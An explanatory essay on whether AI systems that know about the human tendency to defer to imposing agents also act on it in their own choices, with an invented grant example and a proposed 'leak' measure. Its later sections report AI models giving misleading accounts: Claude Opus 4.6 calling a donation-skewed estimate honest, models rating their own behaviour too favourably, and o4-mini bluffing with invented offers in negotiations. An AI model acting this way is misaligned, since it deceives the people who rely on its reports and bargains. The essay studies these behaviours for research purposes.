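# Representing a human bias versus acting on it in an AI system's own decisions

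## How people react to imposing agents, and how AI systems are trained

An imposing agent is any person, group or machine that people treat as important or dangerous because of its size, strength, rank, manner or threats. People tend to give such agents extra weight. They expect them to win disputes and often do what they ask. A cue is the feature that produces this reaction, such as height, a title or a threatening tone. The reaction becomes a bias when people give a cue more weight than it deserves as evidence on the matter at hand. AI systems trained on human writing learn a great deal about this reaction, because people both describe it and write under its influence.

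Suppose a foundation uses an AI system to help award a research prize. Two finalists speak before a panel. One is very tall, speaks very confidently and holds a grand title. The other mumbles, but has done better work by the foundation's criteria. The foundation asks the system whom the panel will choose, and the system correctly names the tall speaker. Then the panel members withdraw over a conflict of interest, and the foundation tells the system to choose the winner itself. The system still has everything it used to make its prediction. Does any of that push its own choice towards the tall speaker?

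A system that can predict exactly how panels behave could still judge the work on its merits, or it could show the same bias in its own judgments. To tell which, one needs to know what the reaction consists of in people and how training turns human text into a system that makes choices.

### Strength, fear, respect and office

The tall speaker has several advantages at once, which psychologists treat as distinct. Physical formidability is the ability to harm an opponent, especially in a fight. Dominance and prestige are two ways of getting rank. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) adopts the scheme of the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in which a dominant person gains influence through threat or fear, while a prestigious person gains it because others admire a skill and defer freely in order to learn it. Formal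 authority comes with an office or role, and its holder may be neither frightening nor admired.

The behavioural evidence for separating dominance from prestige is fairly good. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review of research on pride and status, reports that every study that measured both and accounted for their overlap found them distinct, in small traditional communities as well as in North America. Less is known about the brain. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) notes that almost no human brain-imaging design isolates freely given deference from rank in general, so a finding about "status" in the brain may concern either.

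Prestige also doesn't always follow skill in practice. The 2019 study of naturally occurring groups found both kinds of hierarchy, and neither was related to members' knowledge of the task. A panel that defers to a grand title out of respect can therefore be as wrong as one that defers out of fear.

### Size and strength

Before they can talk, infants expect the bigger party to win. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen et al., 2011) reports five experiments with 144 infants, using animated blocks that each had an eye and a mouth. Infants first watched a large block and a small block cross a platform separately, in opposite directions. The blocks then bumped into each other in the middle, and neither could get across. In one ending, the small block bowed down and moved aside; in the other, the large one did. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. The 16 infants in the first experiment,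 aged 11 to 16 months, looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did.

A second experiment compared infants of different ages. Eight-month-olds showed no such difference, nine-month-olds were borderline, and infants of ten months and over looked longer when the large block yielded. The remaining three experiments tested whether infants simply find a big falling block more interesting to watch, or think big things fall over less easily. The difference disappeared when the same block made the same bow alone on the stage, or behind the other block's back with no conflict between them. The age groups were small, at 16 infants each, and the result for ten-month-olds passed the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. Consistent with these results, a related study from another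 laboratory, *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2012), found that 15-month-olds, and to a lesser extent 12-month-olds, expect dominance between two agents to be stable.

The looking times in the block experiments measure what infants expect of other agents. No infant had to give way to anyone, so this expectation is closer to the system's prediction about the panel than to the panel's own vote. Lukowski, Thomsen and Sarnecka make the same distinction, noting that infants represent rank but must also use that information in their own behaviour to get along in a hierarchy.

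Adults can judge strength with some accuracy from photographs. Sell, Cosmides and colleagues (2009), in *Human adaptations for the visual assessment of strength and fighting ability*, photographed 59 men at a campus gym and measured their upper-body strength on weight-lifting machines. Students then rated how strong each man looked. The averaged ratings correlated with measured strength at 0.71 for photographs of the whole person, 0.66 for the body with the face removed and 0.45 for the face alone. A separate group rated how well each man would do in a fight, and their ratings correlated with the strength ratings at 0.96. Californian students judged the faces of Bolivian forager-farmers (0.52) and Andean herders (0.47) about as accurately as those of men from their own campus. They were much less accurate with women's faces (0.21).

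A correlation of 0.45 means that the averaged face ratings account for about a fifth of the variation in strength, so they are informative but leave plenty of room for error. A single rater is less accurate than the average of many. Raters who could see the body also judged taller men to be stronger than shorter men of equal measured strength, which is closer to a bias. In the whole-person photographs, the standardised effect of height was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for measured strength, though the height effect fell to 0.11 among men recruited outside the gym. Sell and colleagues observe that height also brings reach, which helps in a fight. Height may therefore be fair evidence of fighting ability even though it misleads people about strength, but it is not evidence of the quality of a research project.

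### Faces that look threatening

People judge faces on trustworthiness as well as strength. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, asked 55 people to describe emotionally neutral faces in their own words, sorted the descriptions into traits, and had 327 other people rate the faces on those traits. They used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions. One dimension, roughly how trustworthy the face looked, accounted for 63 percent of the variation. A second, roughly how dominant it looked, accounted for another 18 percent.

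Next they built a computer model that could move a face along either dimension. Exaggerating untrustworthiness made the face begin to look angry, and exaggerating dominance made it more masculine and mature. Across 300 computer-generated faces, ratings of threat rose with dominance (0.68) and fell with trustworthiness (−0.65), as one would expect if a threatening person is someone who could do harm and might want to.

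Oosterhof and Todorov explain these judgments as overgeneralisation. People have good reasons to react to anger and physical power, but they react in the same way to a resting face whose shape merely resembles an angry or powerful one. The resulting judgments are quick but, in their phrase, "not necessarily accurate". This is consistent with the strength findings, since a man's face can be informative about his physical strength without being a reliable guide to his intentions.

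The two-dimensional picture has only partly held up. In *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with 11,570 participants in 41 countries. The model fitted every world region well under the original analysis, which forces the dimensions to be independent, but it generalised much less when they allowed the dimensions to correlate. The model's good fit therefore depends partly on the statistical method. A face can also look stronger without looking more threatening. *Cross-cultural perception of strength, attractiveness, aggressiveness and helpfulness of Maasai male faces* (2024) describes earlier work in which both Maasai and European raters judged face images based on men with a stronger grip to be stronger but less aggressive.

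### Obedience to an office

The best-known evidence on formal authority comes from *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963). The experimenter, a stern 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, was not physically imposing. He told 40 men from the New Haven area that they were taking part in a study of memory at Yale. Each man was to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, which ranged from "Please continue" to telling the participant he had no other choice. The experimenter made no threats, and the men had already been told they could keep their $4.50 payment whatever happened.

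Twenty-six of Milgram's 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Milgram had also described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average, they expected 1.2 percent to reach the maximum, which was too low by a factor of about fifty. The students presumably knew from experience what deferring to authority is like, so having a reaction evidently doesn't make a person good at predicting it.

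Full replications of Milgram's experiment would be unethical, but researchers have run partial ones. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped 70 adults at 150 volts, the point where the learner first protests aloud in the version he copied. He chose that point because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who passed it had continued to the end. Obedience was only slightly lower than 45 years earlier. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used the shortened procedure in Poland. There, 36 of 40 participants pressed every switch up to 150 volts, compared with 31 of another 40 who had first taught the learner the material themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, though the experimenter had to prompt the second group more often.

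The famous 65 percent is a poor guide to obedience in general. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found full obedience in 43.6 percent. The rate depended partly on how legitimate and directive the experimenter was and how close he stood to the participant. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether participants believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked participants how painful the last shocks had been, their average rating was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. But *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, which draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata, reports that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks than those who had doubts. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that Milgram adjusted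 the procedure until compliance was high, then presented the outcome as a lesson about blind obedience. He still accepts that the studies show that situations influence behavior.

Researchers still disagree about why people complied. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which they carried out another person's wishes and no longer felt fully responsible. Others hold that participants identified with the scientific project and followed willingly. Grzyb and Dolinski, who favour Milgram's account, also offer a third explanation, that many people could not face an open clash with the experimenter. About 11 percent of participants completed the series when they could stop without such a clash, compared with about 55 percent when stopping meant confronting him. This gap is hard to explain if most participants simply agreed with what they were doing. Together, the replications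 show that an official-looking person can get many people to do things they would rather not do, though the rates vary widely with the details of the situation.

### A judgment, a feeling and a tendency to act

"The reaction to an imposing agent" covers at least three things. The first is a judgment that the agent matters, will win or could do harm. The second is a feeling, such as fear of a dominant person or awe of a prestigious one. The third is a tendency to yield, pay attention or obey. In everyday life, these usually occur together. *Rebels with a cause?* (2023), for example, describes the typical response to dominance as passive submission driven by fear, which combines a feeling and an action.

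Some experiments show how people judge imposing agents, and others show people yielding to them. The infants and the people rating photographs made judgments, and nobody asked them to yield. Milgram's participants yielded against their own feelings, sweating, trembling, groaning and digging their nails into their skin as they went on pressing the switches. A person may also recognise an agent's power and resent it. According to the same 2023 work, dominant people tend to be disliked, and others are often reluctant to grant them influence voluntarily, although they become more willing in times of economic uncertainty or conflict between groups.

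The last component, the tendency, is the one that matters for the prize. A system that says the panel will probably favour the tall speaker has something that functions like the judgment. Only the system's own award shows whether it also has the tendency, and we can ask about that without deciding whether an AI system feels anything.

### How training produces a system that chooses

Some AI systems are designed with separate parts for prediction and choice. A world model predicts what is the case and what will happen, including what people will do. Training gives the system a score, called reward, for good results. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will bring, both immediately and later, and the system uses it to choose between actions. In the prize case, the world model would predict that the panel will pick the tall speaker, and the value function would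 rank the two possible awards. The panel's taste should make no difference to that ranking if training rewarded awards that met the foundation's criteria, but if training rewarded awards that panels liked, the value function would have learned to track the panel's taste.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, don't start out with a division between representing a bias and acting on it. Developers make them in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the right continuation more likely. Learning how clerks behave around generals helps the model predict a story in which a clerk meets a general. At this stage, the model gets no instruction about whether such behaviour is wise.

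Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare its answers and reward the kind rated higher. They may also give it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that runs. Post-training is a second way for human reactions to influence the model. If the people comparing answers prefer those that defer to a confident expert, training can strengthen deference whether or not anyone intended it.

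Post-training also determines the model's default persona, the character it normally speaks and acts as. After pretraining alone, a model continues a text in whatever voice fits the text, such as a courtier's or a rebel's. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant by default, though a user can usually still ask it to play someone else.

Researchers can look for what drives a model's choices by steering it, which means adding to or subtracting from its internal activity along a chosen direction and seeing how its behaviour changes. To get a direction for high rank, they might record the model's activity while it reads about powerful people and while it reads about people of low rank, then subtract the second average from the first. They could then add that difference while the model weighs the two finalists. If the award moved towards the tall speaker, this would show that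 the direction affects the choice, not just that the model contains information about rank.

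## What it means to represent, forecast, enact and act on a bias

When people say that an AI system "has" a human bias, they may mean any of four things. In the prize case, the bias is towards the tall speaker. The system may represent this bias, meaning that it contains information that stands for people's tendency to favour tall speakers and that its processing can use. It may forecast the bias's effect, for example by predicting that the panel will probably choose the tall speaker. It may enact the bias, behaving as an easily impressed panel member would because a role or an instruction calls for it. Or it may act on the bias, meaning that the bias influences its own decision on the task when nobody has asked it to predict people or play a character.

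If the foundation has asked the system to choose the winner on merit, only a bias in the system's own decision deprives the better researcher of the prize. But representing, forecasting, enacting and acting on a bias often occur together, so it's easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

### How the four come apart

A system can represent a bias and still fail to reproduce it when it stands in for people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models as "digital twins", meant to answer as particular people would. One task tested for anchoring, the habit of pulling a numerical guess towards a number one has just seen, by asking how many countries Africa has. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases, and the anchors made almost no difference to the models' answers. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions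 of anchoring, but they didn't answer like people who are subject to it.

Predicting people's choices and choosing well are also separate skills. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that return a decision in one step, alongside general-purpose models, on established psychology experiments. One was a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes without notice. Minitaur, a model trained on records of human choices, was the best of the seven open models at predicting what participants did, but only 28.2 percent of its own choices were correct. Nox chose correctly most often, at 32.1 percent, but predicted people worse than a uniform guess would. This difference depended partly on how Hou turned the models' probabilities into choices. When every model took its most probable option, Minitaur's own choices were also the most accurate. On another task, Nox led at both prediction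 and choice. Card sorting tests skill rather than bias, so these results show only that the model that best predicts people is not always the one that chooses best.

A model can enact a bias without forecasting people's choices accurately or showing that bias in its own ordinary choices. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) gave people and models the same six choice problems after a chat. In one problem, about an investment, people showed almost no preference for the status quo, with effect sizes of 0.08 after a simple chat and 0.04 after a complex one. GPT-4.1 also showed almost none (0.15 and 0.01) when told only that it was a participant in a study. When told to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", it enacted a strong status quo bias that people had barely shown, with effects of 2.77 and 2.76 on a scale that ends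 at about 3.14.

The gap between internal information and behaviour is harder to study, because researchers have to look inside the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this with three small open models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They derived a direction for expertise from sentences by self-described experts and novices. Mentioning a user's gender, race or income shifted the models' internal activity along that direction. The complexity of the models' answers changed with income but was largely unaffected by race or gender. In a second task, the models screened 111 résumés for an IT job under names that signalled different races and genders, and hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

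The expertise direction could still affect hiring. When Fuentes and Mueller steered Llama-3-8B away from it, the share of candidates the model would hire fell from 95.3 to 41.2 percent, although this steering may have a larger effect than any name on a résumé. They found a bias in the models' own internal estimate of competence. A system could have such a bias without containing the information that people are biased, or contain that information without having the bias.

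A system's own decisions can also be biased when it isn't modelling anybody. Training might teach it to favour grand titles without teaching it that people do the same. That would be an inherited bias, which training builds into the system's decisions whether or not it is forecasting anyone. A leak occurs when the system's representation of a human bias changes its own decision in a task where that bias is irrelevant. Both could lead to the same awards, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

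### An invented grant decision

The following case and its numbers are invented. A foundation has one grant to award on merit and two proposals, A and B, of equal merit. One presenter is imposing. The staff give the case to an AI system many times, pairing the imposing presenter with A in half the runs and with B in the other half, and change nothing else.

The staff first ask the system whom a human panel would choose. It forecasts that the panel will pick the imposing presenter 65 percent of the time, so moving that presenter from B to A raises A's forecast chance from 35 to 65 percent, an effect of 30 points. In separate runs, the staff ask the system to award the grant itself. It picks the imposing presenter 60 percent of the time, so the same move raises A's chance from 40 to 60 percent, an effect of 20 points. With equal proposals, a judge who looked only at merit would show an effect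 of zero.

Next, the staff tell the system that this panel ignores presence, and repeat everything. The forecast effect falls to 0, as it should. The system's own effect falls to 5 points, although the panel's habits have no bearing on which proposal is better.

| Effect of the imposing presenter (invented figures) | Before the system learns about the panel | After it learns that the panel ignores presence | Change |
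|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the panel's choice | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| System's own award | 20 points | 5 points | 15 points |

So 15 of the 20 points of bias in the system's own awards followed the forecast. The leak is 15/30, or 0.5, which means that one point of bias appears in the system's own choices for every two points it forecasts for the panel. The other 5 points remained when the forecast bias was gone, and may be inherited bias. The foundation would need a different remedy for each part. Withholding information about panels from the system might reduce the leak, but would not remove a preference learned in training.

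### The general measure

Call the system's own effect O. It is the difference in how often the system chooses an option when only the cue is switched, from the other option to this one. Call the same difference in its forecasts F. Measure both before and after changing what the system believes about the people it is forecasting, and mark the two occasions 1 and 0. Then

leak = (O₁ − O₀) / (F₁ − F₀).

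A leak of 0 means the system's own choices don't change however biased it expects people to be, and a leak of 1 means they change point for point with the forecast. If the new information doesn't reduce the forecast effect to zero, one can estimate the remainder as O₁ − leak × F₁, which in the example is 20 − 0.5 × 30 = 5. This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, which one can check by testing several panels with different degrees of bias.

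Researchers already use the first half of this measure. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compare how often a model accepts an application with and without a given feature. In one test, a single sentence about religious affiliation raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points for applicants from minority religions. They call any such systematic shift a bias, whether or not it is unfair. In the grant example, bias has the narrower meaning of giving a cue more weight than it merits as evidence, so the proposals have to be equally good.

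In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison to study a related problem, where a model's own values shift its answers, rather than its picture of other people's biases. They ask the model for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mention that an estimate above some threshold will send money to a good cause. A second prompt reverses the rule. Their score is twice the amount by which the share of estimates on the "good" side exceeds one half. The grant system's 60 percent would score 0.2, the same 20 points as before.

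The second half, changing only the forecast human bias, is less common and easier to get wrong. Experiments on loss aversion such as *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) come close to it by giving a model research on the human bias. A system told that "this panel ignores presence" may take this as a hint to ignore presence too. Its own effect would then fall even if the forecast played no part, making the leak look larger than it is. One check is to describe a panel that favours imposing presenters more than usual and see whether the system's own effect rises. Another is to describe a panel unconnected with the grant. The new information may also change the forecast for one panel without changing the system's general picture of people, so some of the 5 remaining points could still come from that picture.

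The panel's taste must also be irrelevant to the task. If the winner later had to work with the panel, considering the panel's reactions might be strategy or sound inference rather than bias.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. With 100 awards in each arrangement, an unbiased system would show a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about half the time by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues needed 2,500 loan applications to establish their 3.7-point effect. The measured bias also depends on the form of the question. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 less biased when it answered yes or no about one person than when it divided two roles between two people. A test that scored each proposal alone might therefore miss a bias that appears when the system has to choose between them.

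### Hard cases

An actor who plays a timid clerk and bows to a general is enacting deference, and so is a model that plays the clerk at a user's request. But roles can also affect real work. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave AI agents demographic personas unrelated to their tasks. GPT-4o-mini's performance dropped by as much as 19 percent under racial personas, while performance on technical tasks, such as working with a database, usually changed by 2 to 5 percent. If the foundation asked its system to write in a courtier's voice and to award the grant on merit, the role would apply only to the voice. The award would still be the system's own decision, and any influence the role had on it would be a fault in that decision.

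A pollster who predicts that voters will favour the taller candidate is making a forecast about them. She may be swayed by height in her own vote too, or she may vote for the shorter candidate. We can't infer which from the accuracy of her forecasts. Likewise, we can't infer from how well a model predicts panels' responses whether it has the same bias in its own decisions.

Whether an adviser should take a client's bias into account depends on the request. An adviser asked "Which of these would my client choose?" has to make a forecast, and an honest one includes the client's weakness for confident salesmen. If the question is "Which should my client choose?", the adviser has to give their own judgment. If the salesman's confidence affects that judgment, either the adviser's knowledge of the client's weakness has leaked into it or the adviser shares the weakness. The request "Buy whichever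 my client would like best" falls in between. The adviser makes a real choice, but the client's taste is part of the task, so following it isn't a leak.

The instruction to answer "as people do" can mean predicting the most likely choice or imitating people one at a time. Suppose 65 percent of people would choose the imposing presenter. A system predicting the most likely choice should name that presenter every time, while a system imitating individuals should do so in about 65 percent of runs. A rate of 100 percent is therefore correct for the prediction but greatly exaggerates the bias in the imitation. Neither rate shows how the system would award a grant itself.

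The hardest case is a system whose only output is a prediction. It makes no decision until someone connects its output to an action. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes this connection in its model of decision-making, where an actor playing Alice predicts what "Alice" would do and the prediction directly becomes Alice's action. If the foundation awarded grants directly from the system's forecast of the panel's choices, the awards would show the full 30-point effect, and the combined arrangement would have a leak of 1. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but the foundation would be wrong to use it to decide who deserves a grant.

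Language models are close to this case, because post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to a direction in a model's internal activity, and reports that deliberate prompting or certain ordinary conversations can move a model away from that default. So the assistant is a character too, and one could describe all its choices as enactment. It still makes sense to count them as the model's own decisions, because the model does the work people give it as this character. Because the character can drift, a test of its decisions should resemble the conversations in which it will make them.

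### Why a model's word doesn't settle it

Several studies show that asking a system whether it favours imposing people gives only weak evidence of whether it does. Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. They then had GPT-4 and seven other models make small decisions about pairs of people, such as which of two job candidates should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. The eight models' decisions showed a significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Most of these biases ran against the marginalised group, though the models favoured gay candidates. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it mostly failed to detect any.

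Li, Shirado and Das found an even wider gap in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025). They described a decision, such as evacuating before a flood, and asked GPT-4o which social group the person who made it probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. The answers showed a significant bias in 1 of 12 cases. They then had GPT-4o write characters from each group and choose for them, and the groups' choices differed significantly in 11 of the 12. The average gap between the groups most and least likely to make a given choice was 0.083 in the first test and 0.549 in the second, out of a maximum of 1. The "actions" in the title are those of invented characters, so the study compares what GPT-4o stated about people with how it enacted them, and does not test what the model would decide for itself.

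A model can also state a bias that its decisions don't show. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, then had them choose which to rely on. Most models stated more trust in the human and then chose the algorithm. The typical model was 2.62 times as likely to favor the human in its ratings as in its choices.

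These studies used models that are now old, but newer ones don't seem to describe their own behaviour much more accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, and on an evaluation of demographic bias in decisions it was −0.11. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24. But with the same questions, their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so the models were drawing on a general idea of how AI systems behave. They also described themselves too favourably, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

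The reasoning a model writes before a decision doesn't reliably show whether it is acting on a bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen résumés under explicit instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. They examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the signals of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The bias favoured Black and female candidates, so a model that departs from merit isn't necessarily copying the familiar human prejudice.

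This kind of bias is a difference in how a system decides comparable cases. Suppose a system chooses proposal A, which had the more imposing presenter. The choice is biased only if the system would have chosen proposal B had B's presenter been the imposing one, and a system that makes a single award never processes that other case. Training can also change what a model states about bias without changing how it chooses. A developer can easily reward a model for disavowing prejudice, but detecting a 5-point bias in its choices takes thousands of paired decisions.

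The giraffe question shows how much a model's statements and choices can differ within one answer. In a run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and kept lowering its estimate until it reached 36 million, while still calling the estimate honest in its reasoning. Over many runs, Betley and colleagues measured a bias of about 0.8 in that model and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.16 in GPT-5.6. Unlike Claude, Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that the donation had affected its number. Such admissions are useful evidence of bias, but Claude's bias was just as large despite its assurances of honesty.

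## When giving weight to a powerful agent is not a bias

The grant decision was a simple case, because a presenter's presence has no bearing on the merit of a proposal. In many other decisions, power matters. If a large company threatens to sue a small one over a trademark, the small company may be wise to change its name even if it has the better claim. An AI system could advise this without having picked up any human awe of large companies. Deference alone therefore doesn't show that a system has a human bias. To recognise a bias, one first needs to know how much deference the facts justify.

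### A contest in numbers

Biologists worked out the basic logic for animals competing over food, territory or mates. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, asked when an animal should escalate a dispute into a fight and when it should retreat. An animal's ability to win such a fight is its resource-holding potential, which depends on things like size, weapons and position. If the prize is worth V, losing a fight costs D and the chance of winning is x, then fighting is worth

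xV − (1 − x)D.

Suppose winning the prize is worth 10, losing a fight is worth −10 and yielding is worth 0. For an animal with a 70 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 7 − 3 = 4. For its rival, with a 30 percent chance, fighting is worth 3 − 7 = −4, so yielding is better. With these values, fighting is better than yielding only when the chance of winning is above 50 percent.

This calculation assumes that the rival will fight back. If the rival were sure to retreat, even a weak animal should press its claim and take the full 10. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can beat once the whole population has adopted it. By their conditions, the figures above allow only one such strategy, "escalate if stronger, yield if weaker". If the loser of a fight lost less than about 4.3, both animals would do best to fight. If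 it lost more than about 23, the opposite strategy, in which the stronger animal gives way, would also be stable, though Maynard Smith and Parker thought it unlikely to arise in nature.

More recent models use the same calculation. In *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024), the value of a full fight is the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the chance of losing times the harm from losing. The formula doesn't include fear or respect. An animal may need fear to make it retreat in time, but a system that compared the values of fighting and retreating would retreat from the same fights.

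### Deference without human instincts

Very simple animals yield to stronger rivals. Rudin and Briffa (2011), in *The logical polyp*, studied fights between beadlet sea anemones, which have no centralised nervous system, and found that they follow decision rules based on self-assessment. An anemone using such a rule responds to its own exertion and injuries. Since a weaker animal tends to reach its limit sooner, it can yield to a stronger one without representing its rival's strength.

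Theory also predicts the success of a more discerning strategy, called Assessor, which fights weaker rivals and yields to stronger ones. If anemones used this strategy, the effect of one animal's genes should depend on its opponent's genes. Lane, Wilson and Briffa (2020) tested for this pattern in *Analysis of direct and indirect genetic effects in fighting sea anemones*. They staged 86 contests between juvenile anemones and found no evidence of the pattern, although the genes of both animals influenced who won. The anemones are therefore good evidence that yielding can arise without anything like human psychology, but they are not good evidence that anemones keep track of who is powerful.

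Artificial agents can develop deference without any human data. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents by trial and error on the game of Chicken. In each round, two agents chose "hawk" or "dove". A hawk facing a dove scored 5 and the dove lost 2, two doves scored nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. The agents were equally strong, and each could see only its opponent's identifying number. Pairs still settled into a pattern in which one agent played hawk and the other deferred by playing dove. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, so the ranks were largely arbitrary. When Rachum and colleagues scrambled the identifying numbers, the pattern weakened because agents could no longer tell which opponent they were facing.

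Whatever an agent's goal is, if others can obstruct it, the agent does better by taking account of who can do so. Very different minds may therefore all come to pay attention to power. But this reasoning only supports attention to things that affect the outcome. It gives no reason to favour a tall speaker for a research prize, so a system that does this is more likely to have learned it from human text or human feedback than to have developed it out of strategic necessity.

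### What a cue is worth

An agent rarely knows its exact chance of winning, so it has to estimate that chance from cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared cues to a lens through which a person views something they can't observe directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains that cues are only probabilistic and can mislead. A cue's validity is how closely it correlates with what is being judged, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

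Suppose an agent with a 70 percent chance of winning meets a rival with a very loud voice. If loudness doesn't help predict who wins, the chance is still 70 percent and fighting is worth 4 points. An agent that yields because of the voice is biased and gives up those points. If loudness is slightly predictive and lowers the agent's chance to 67 percent, fighting is worth 3.4 points and the agent should still fight. A weak cue should change the decision only when the odds are already close to break-even.

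People seem to overrate loud voices. In *Roar of a Champion*, Šebesta, Třebický and colleagues (2019) recorded 40 amateur mixed martial arts fighters counting to ten and roaring, then asked 63 listeners how well each man would do in a physical fight. The listeners agreed closely with one another and gave louder men higher ratings, but the fight records give no sign that their ratings were accurate. Among the 29 fighters with enough recorded fights, the ratings had almost no correlation with the proportion of fights won (−0.05 for speech and −0.12 for roars), though with so small a sample the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

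Pitch has been easier to study on a large scale. Aung, Goetz and colleagues (2021), in *Low fundamental and formant frequencies predict fighting ability*, collected 1,312 voice recordings of 475 fighters from an elite league. Fighters with deeper voices tended to be larger and more experienced, but they were no more successful against opponents in the same weight class, and pitch explained only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in fighting ability. Pitch might be more informative outside the league, where fighting ability varies more widely. Even so, a meta-analysis cited in *Vocal Cues to Male Physical Formidability* found a correlation of only −0.07 between pitch and upper-body strength. A deep voice reliably distinguishes a man from a child, so the usefulness of pitch depends on who is being compared.

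### From bodies to software

Size is fairly good evidence of strength in animals because a large body is hard to fake and helps in a fight. Other features, such as raised fur, only make an animal look like a better fighter. Dashtbali and colleagues compare these displays with weapons such as antlers, which raise an animal's actual fighting ability. In their model, both can grow far beyond the size that would otherwise be best, but weapons grow larger because they also help win fights. Both take resources to maintain.

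For a software agent, the size of an avatar or the volume of a synthetic voice is a setting. Raising it takes almost no effort and gives the agent no extra power in a dispute. Such cues are therefore probably almost useless for judging another software agent's power, unless custom or a technical restriction ties them to something real. Maynard Smith and Parker found that bluffing spreads when rivals can't distinguish it from real strength, and that the ability to detect it is likely to limit it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some language models, especially o4-mini, bluffed when bargaining by inventing alternative offers to strengthen their position. Other agents should give such claims little weight unless they can check them.

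An aggressive manner may also be a poor sign of bargaining strength. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Some employees asked for hard bargaining, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what they received or paid once the analysis controlled for their higher asking prices. In the runs that mixed two models, however, the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when the seller was the stronger model, Opus 4.5, rather than Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. An agent in this market would have learned more from knowing which model it faced than from its opponent's tone.

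In other settings, an agent's manner is informative. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models personas for a buying and selling game, and competitive or cunning sellers did very well against altruistic or cooperative buyers. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers run on five models, most of them older. Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as steeply per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. Angry buyers rejected the deal in 87 percent of negotiations, so the sellers had good reason to treat anger as a sign that the buyer might leave. The concessions rarely helped, since angry buyers agreed to a purchase only 0.39 percent of the time. The sellers may have misjudged what a lower price would achieve, but their concessions alone don't show a human-like bias.

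Some forms of power matter just as much between software agents as between people. An agent that controls a budget, computing power or access to a database can change what another agent is able to do. A valid court order binds a company even if it is politely worded. In the contest model, these forms of power change V, D or x. A grand title in a username changes none of them, though it may be worth checking whether the agent actually holds that office.

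### Acting on other people's reactions
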